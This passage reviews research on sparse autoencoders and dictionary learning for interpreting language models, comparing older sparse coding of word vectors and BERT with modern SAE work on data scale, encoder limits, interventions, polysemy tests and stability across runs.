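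In later toy experiments, sparse autoencoders learned combinations of features instead of the individual features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 post, reported this result. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when toy autoencoders were allowed too few active atoms per vector, one that mixed correlated features reconstructed the data better than one with the correct atoms. Researchers who compared the two only on sparsity and reconstruction error would therefore choose the wrong one. The study also found signs of the same problem in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model.

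Shortly after the 2022 report, a reader proposed testing the method on data with few or no underlying features to see whether it would still find some, which the researchers had not done. In a related test, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers with ones trained on transformers with random weights, and found broadly similar quality scores. The random transformers' activations may inherit some structure from the text they process, but high scores still do not show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Artificial data with known features therefore remain useful for studying how autoencoders fail, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a benchmark of such data for use alongside tests on language models.

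## How this work differs from present-day sparse autoencoders

Two papers that first appeared in 2023 brought sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into regular use on language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Huben and colleagues trained them on two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

Bricken's and Huben's groups both credit the earlier work. Bricken and colleagues say their way of decomposing activations is not new, because dictionary learning uses the same factorisation. They credit Faruqui's and Arora's groups with using sparse coding to find linear structure in word vectors, and Subramanian's group with doing the same using a sparse autoencoder. They also cite Zhang's and Panigrahi's groups, and credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring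 them as one approach among several. Huben and colleagues build on the report by Sharkey's group, trace the problem to Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, and call Yun's study of BERT similar to their own.

Bricken and colleagues describe Yun's dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it has fewer atoms than the hidden states have dimensions. This suggests that the 532 factors on Yun's website are the whole dictionary.

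| | Word vectors and BERT, 2015 to 2022 | Sparse autoencoders since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Usually one vector per word, for 15,000 to about 300,000 words | One activation per token, up to billions |
| Finding the codes | Usually a separate search for each vector | One pass through an encoder |
| Dictionary size | Mostly 1,000 to 3,000 atoms | 512 to 131,072 in 2023, and up to 16 million since |
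| Evidence | Top words, human judges, benchmark tasks | Automated explanations, loss after replacing activations, interventions |
| Aim | Better word features, sense separation, visualisation | Explaining a model's computation |

### Data and dictionary size

Arora and colleagues fitted 2,000 atoms to about 60,000 word vectors, or about 30 vectors per atom. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, each a list of 512 neuron values for one token. That is about 2 million activations per atom for the dictionary they studied most, which has 4,096 atoms, and about 61,000 per atom for their largest, which has 131,072. They found that training on more data made the atoms, which they call features, subjectively sharper.

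Arora's dictionary had only one vector per word to learn from, whereas an SAE receives a separate activation for each occurrence of a word. The amount of text differs much less than the number of vectors, because Arora's word vectors came from 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

Theory also suggests that larger dictionaries need more data. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simplified statistical model in which the minimum number of examples needed to identify a dictionary grows with the square of the number of atoms, so four times as many atoms would need about sixteen times as many examples. A vocabulary cannot grow to match. A dictionary of 131,072 atoms would have nearly two atoms for each of the 68,430 words in the early version of Arora's paper.

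The dictionaries differ less in size relative to the vectors. Arora's 2,000 atoms are about 7 times the 300 dimensions of the word vectors. Bricken's main dictionary is 8 times the number of neurons, and the largest is 256 times. Later dictionaries are bigger still. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) mentions an SAE with 16 million hidden units trained on GPT-4.

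Larger dictionaries divide meanings more finely, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their 512-feature dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three. One responds mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The 16,384-feature dictionary has many more base64 features.

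Khodak and colleagues found that discourse atoms became repetitive beyond a few thousand. Bricken and colleagues' finer features can have different effects on the model's predictions, so they are not all repetitions. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical text makes words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely to come next. A finer feature in a larger dictionary, for "the" in writing about machine learning, does the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

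It is less clear whether the model itself has separate features for "the" in each subject. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the ℓ1 penalty may favour features that combine "the" with a subject, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two, but they believe that many of these combinations are real. With separate features, the model could only add the two effects on the next word, while a combined feature allows a sharper prediction. The same question arose with word vectors, where "ferrari" could be a sum of atoms for cars and Italian things or have its own atom. Bricken and colleagues conclude that finding the correct number of features may matter less than they had thought.

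### One pass instead of a search

Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE for two reasons after trying several classic dictionary learning methods. An SAE scales easily to billions of examples. They also worried that an iterative search might be too strong and recover features that the transformer itself cannot access from its activations. Exact recovery is NP-hard, so the transformer is certainly not doing it. An SAE's encoder closely resembles a transformer's MLP layer, so it should have about the same power to pick out features.

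An SAE's encoder computes each code in one pass, which makes the codes less accurate than solving a separate problem for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding, where *amortised* means that one learned function serves every input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the loss of the encoder's code and the lowest loss that any code could reach with the same dictionary.

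In the earlier example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a single-layer encoder had to leave the third atom off for the vector (0.6, 0.8) to get two other vectors right. With λ = 0.2, the best code for this vector has a coefficient of 0.9 on the third atom and a loss of 0.19. Without the third atom, the best code has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.7 on the other two and a loss of 0.26. The gap for this vector is 0.07.

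O'Neill and colleagues prove a general limit on SAEs with a single-layer encoder. The proof covers N features, at most K of them active at once, stored in M dimensions, with K at least 2 and M smaller than N. Even when the dictionary allows a good algorithm to recover every code exactly, such an SAE cannot do so. The encoder's linear layer produces N numbers, but these can vary in at most M independent directions because the input has only M dimensions. The ReLU that follows cannot fully make up for this.

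The researchers compared sparse coding with an SAE on artificial data with 16 features, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding's codes matched the true ones over 10 per cent better than the SAE's did, and its dictionary was about 10 per cent better. When they supplied the true dictionary, a search that started from the SAE's codes gave the best results.

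The evidence from a real model is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, with 406 million tokens and 16,896 features each, and scored 500 features per method using automated explanations from GPT-4o. The median score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and iterative sparse coding, and 0.83 for an autoencoder whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. Sparse coding reconstructed the activations slightly worse than the SAE, with a normalised error of 0.070 against 0.061. They think they probably trained sparse coding poorly, so this experiment does not show how much a good search would help.

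They use the result for the extra layer to argue that Anthropic's restriction on the encoder is too strict. A hidden state results from many rounds of computation, so a more complex encoder may suit it better. But their scores measure how easy a feature is to describe, and a feature can be easy to describe even if the model never uses it. To decide between the two positions, one would have to remove each method's features from the running model and compare the effects.

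Anthropic's concern is that a search for codes may find directions that the model's own layers cannot isolate. This applies to BERT but not to fixed word vectors, because no later layers process them. Yun and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps to find each code, so they could have found such directions in BERT.

### The older algorithm on modern activations

Valentin and colleagues tested whether the older approach could compete with SAEs if it ran on the same kind of data. They adapted k-SVD, the algorithm that Arora and colleagues used to find discourse atoms, and made four main changes:

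- It computes the dot products between all pairs of atoms once, in advance, so the search for codes needs only simple additions and look-ups.
- It keeps each coefficient once it has chosen it, instead of recomputing all of them after each new atom.
- It updates many atoms at the same time instead of one after another.
- It uses a new batch of 65,536 vectors in each round instead of the whole dataset.

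The modified algorithm is up to 10,000 times faster than k-SVD, though not mathematically equivalent to it. A full run on 2.6 million hidden states from Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 atoms and 20 active atoms per vector, took about 8 minutes. The researchers estimate that the original algorithm would have taken over 30 days.

The DB-KSVD dictionaries were evaluated on six SAEBench measures, including automated interpretability and how well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its hidden states. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD scored better than the standard ReLU SAE on everything except automated interpretability and one setting of sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to identify a labelled concept. It was generally competitive with newer kinds of SAE, except on automated interpretability. Trends were similar with 16,384 atoms and on the smaller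 model Pythia-160M.

The weak interpretability scores may come from near-duplicate atoms, since many atoms in DB-KSVD's dictionaries pointed in almost the same direction as another atom. Valentin and colleagues reduced this duplication by dividing the atoms into groups of increasing size and fitting each group to what the previous ones had left unexplained. The interpretability scores improved, but replacing the hidden states with reconstructions harmed the model's predictions slightly more than before. The same change to SAEs had produced a similar trade-off.

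These results suggest that the choice between a search and an encoder is not the most important difference between the two generations. Valentin and colleagues suggest that the two methods may perform alike because both are close to the best possible result. They may also perform alike because they share the same weaknesses. Both reward sparse reconstruction, so both could merge features that often occur together, and the benchmark can't check for this because it has no list of the model's true features.

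The comparison also covers a limited range of sizes. The researchers saw no further improvement in their own indicators beyond 2.6 million vectors, but they acknowledge that explaining a model fully may require more. An SAE is also much simpler to implement.

### Testing features in the running model

Bricken and colleagues wanted to explain what the transformer's MLP layer computes, so they set three requirements for a decomposition. A researcher should be able to describe when each feature is active and how it affects the model's later steps, and the features should account for much of what the layer does. Studies of fixed word vectors could meet only the first requirement, since a table of vectors has no later steps.

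Their most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature. Its share of the activating tokens is 25 per cent where the feature is barely active and 98 per cent where the activation is above 5. When the researchers set the feature to zero while the model ran, the model predicted Arabic text less accurately. They also fixed features at high values while the model wrote, and the text matched their interpretations of the features.

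The dictionary learning used only the layer's activations, not their effects on the output, so when a feature both responds to Arabic and makes Arabic more likely, the two observations support each other. Zhang and colleagues edited word vectors, for example turning "king" into "queen", but this is weaker evidence because they looked up the answers in the same table of vectors they had learned the factors from.

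Bricken and colleagues say they chose the features for these detailed studies because they were easy to analyse, so they also tested randomly sampled ones. One of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Anthropic's Claude also wrote explanations of the features and neurons, then used them to judge which next tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These tests left out about 11 per cent of the 4,096 features, which were never or almost never active.

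To test how much of the layer the features captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. This raised the model's loss by 21 per cent of the increase that removing the layer would cause, so the features recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. The dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent. The researchers warn against reading too much into these figures, because the remaining loss may depend on a very large number of rare features. The older studies reported nothing comparable. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues gave the share of variance their atoms explained, but that measure counts every part of a vector equally, whether or not a model uses it.

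Huben and colleagues tested SAE features on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. In a typical sentence, Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model should answer "Bob". They also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied some of the feature values from that run into the first one, and measured how close this brought the model's predictions to those for the "Vanessa" sentence. A given effect required changing fewer SAE features than principal components. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

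They also compared automated interpretability scores with those of rotation methods previously used on word vectors. SAE features scored far higher overall than principal components and independent components (ICA), but the advantage shrank in later layers. In layer 4 of the smaller model, the SAE scored about the same as ICA, and it was hardly better than the alternatives in the final layer. The scores come from 150 features per method, and ICA ran on only about 4 million hidden states because it was slow to converge.

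Interventions are the biggest improvement over the older evidence, because they can show that a feature affects what the model does. They need a model that can be run, but they don't need an SAE, so Yun and colleagues could have done them with BERT in 2021.

### Tests on ambiguous words

Arora and colleagues developed discourse atoms to separate the senses of a word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs do this. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset, and both sentences in a pair contain the same target word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences for half of the pairs and different meanings for the other half, as "space" does in a sentence about astronauts and one about a gap between someone's teeth.

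The researchers ran GPT-2 small on each sentence and recorded which SAE feature was most active on the target word. The top feature should be the same if the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and different if it doesn't. Accuracy rose with dictionary size until the dictionary had about 64 times as many features as the model has dimensions, then levelled off.

Minegishi and colleagues also compared the plain ReLU encoder with two newer ones: JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest. Both were designed to reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, but ReLU had the best F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. The researchers conclude that a better trade-off between error and sparsity does not necessarily separate meanings better. However, their TopK encoders kept 96, 192 or 384 features, while Valentin and colleagues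 used between 20 and 80 active atoms. Recall improved as k fell, so the ranking might change at smaller, more typical values of k. By default, Minegishi and colleagues also trained the SAEs on text from the test's own dataset, so the results may not carry over to SAEs trained on general text.

Specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings that have different top features, is easy to misread. The researchers confirmed that an SAE that activates features at random has nearly perfect specificity, because it almost never chooses the same top feature twice. They report that specificity improves from around layer 6 and is highest for a layer's attention output. The attention result is doubtful evidence of better sense separation, because attention also had the lowest F1 score.

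Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may not represent the word's meaning. To interpret each top feature, they listed the tokens it makes more likely. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, these include "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, they include "oons" and "park". The researchers take "park" as a sign of a social gathering, but the feature seems more likely to be completing "balloons" and "ballpark".

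This task differs from that of Arora and colleagues, who had to find several senses in a single fixed vector. Here, GPT-2 had already used the sentence to compute the activation that the SAE received. Berend's work on BERT is closer because it also used contextual vectors. Berend used labelled examples to choose a word's sense from its whole sparse code, instead of relying on the strongest feature. Minegishi and colleagues similarly suggest comparing all of a word's active features.

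### Transformers with random weights

If features reflect what a model has learned, an untrained model should not have features of the same quality. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored explanations of 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing, the test based on highlighted tokens.

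Trained and random models had similar scores. Both were far from the scores of a control that used a new random input vector for every occurrence of a token, so its input had no connection to the text. A random transformer receives a distinct vector for each token, so its activations still depend on the text.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. In the random models, features in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to explain, which helps account for the high scores.

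Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control two years earlier by shuffling the numbers within each of their transformer's weight matrices. Many of the features they found responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does. The two groups largely agree about what features from randomized transformers look like, but Heap and colleagues' automated scores did not detect the difference that Bricken and colleagues saw when they inspected the features by hand.

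Comparison with a randomly initialised model would mean little for fixed word vectors. An untrained word2vec model assigns each word a random vector, so its dictionary would have no meaningful atoms. Word vectors are also meant to summarise patterns in a corpus, so it is not a problem if their atoms reflect the data. The comparison would be more informative for BERT, whose hidden states depend on both the text and the computation, but Yun and colleagues did not report one. A random network might also have produced a factor like the one for the word "park", but it is much less likely to have produced the one for unit conversions, which responds to a pattern of several tokens.

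### Whether two runs find the same dictionary

SAEs trained from different random starting values often learn different features. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary more.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the unstable features each have little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and that most respond to rare surface forms of text. Together, though, they span subspaces that recur between runs. For example, two runs might each find two features in the same plane, but at different angles. This is the rotation problem of word vectors on a smaller scale, and it suggests that a group of related atoms can be more reliable than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues had also worked with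 groups of factors, but they grouped factors that were active in the same words.

Arora and colleagues' discourse atoms were more consistent across runs, since combining the atoms from separate runs produced a set hardly larger than a single run's. The figures are not directly comparable, because Arora's dictionary was small and allowed only five atoms per word, and the studies used different rules for deciding when two atoms match.

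Theory guarantees a unique answer only under strict conditions, which neither generation clearly meets. One condition that Valentin and colleagues cite concerns the coherence μ of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its atoms. If the dictionary is known and a vector is an exact sum of k atoms, the code is certain to be unique and recoverable when

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

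For Arora's five atoms per word, the theorem guarantees unique codes only if every pair of atoms has a cosine below 0.11. About one in 18 pairs of random directions in 300 dimensions exceeds this limit. For an SAE with 20 active features on Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the limit is 0.026, and about one random pair in five exceeds it. Codes can still be unique when the condition fails.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that classical dictionary learning often finds the same solution each time but does not scale well, while SAEs scale easily but are unstable. They also prove that learning the same dictionary twice does not guarantee the same codes. For example, with the three atoms used above, two encoders could rebuild the vector (1.2, 1.6) perfectly with different codes, and a researcher would then describe it in two different ways.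 The theorem applies to any sparse code, so it also applies to the codes behind descriptions such as Zhang's of the factors in "apple".

They trace part of the instability to requiring non-negative coefficients. Under this constraint, SAEs often learn pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions, which uses up capacity and makes the dictionary more coherent. Zhang's and Yun's groups also required non-negative coefficients, so their dictionaries could have the same problem.

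Nelson and colleagues allowed negative coefficients and worked towards dictionaries in which atoms that occur together are nearly perpendicular. The reconstruction then has nearly the same length as the code. The atoms (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) are far from perpendicular, so the squared length of the reconstruction is 3.6 with coefficients of 1 and 1 but 0.4 with 1 and −1, although the code's squared length is 2 in both cases. The revised SAEs had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs and were more stable between runs.

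A stable result could still be wrong. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a dictionary with more atoms than there are true features can reach zero reconstruction loss, under a standard approximation, without containing any of those features. Training can also get stuck in a poor solution. In their example with two features at right angles and two hidden units, one unit responds to both features and always outputs their midpoint, while the other is never active. The total loss is 1, compared with 0 for the correct solution, but small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce it.

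K-SVD can get stuck in a similar way, because its dictionary step updates each atom using only the words whose codes already include it. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some atoms to known directions, which improved recovery of the true features in their tests. For word vectors, groups of labelled words could supply such directions, as they did for the rotation methods that found a sentiment axis.
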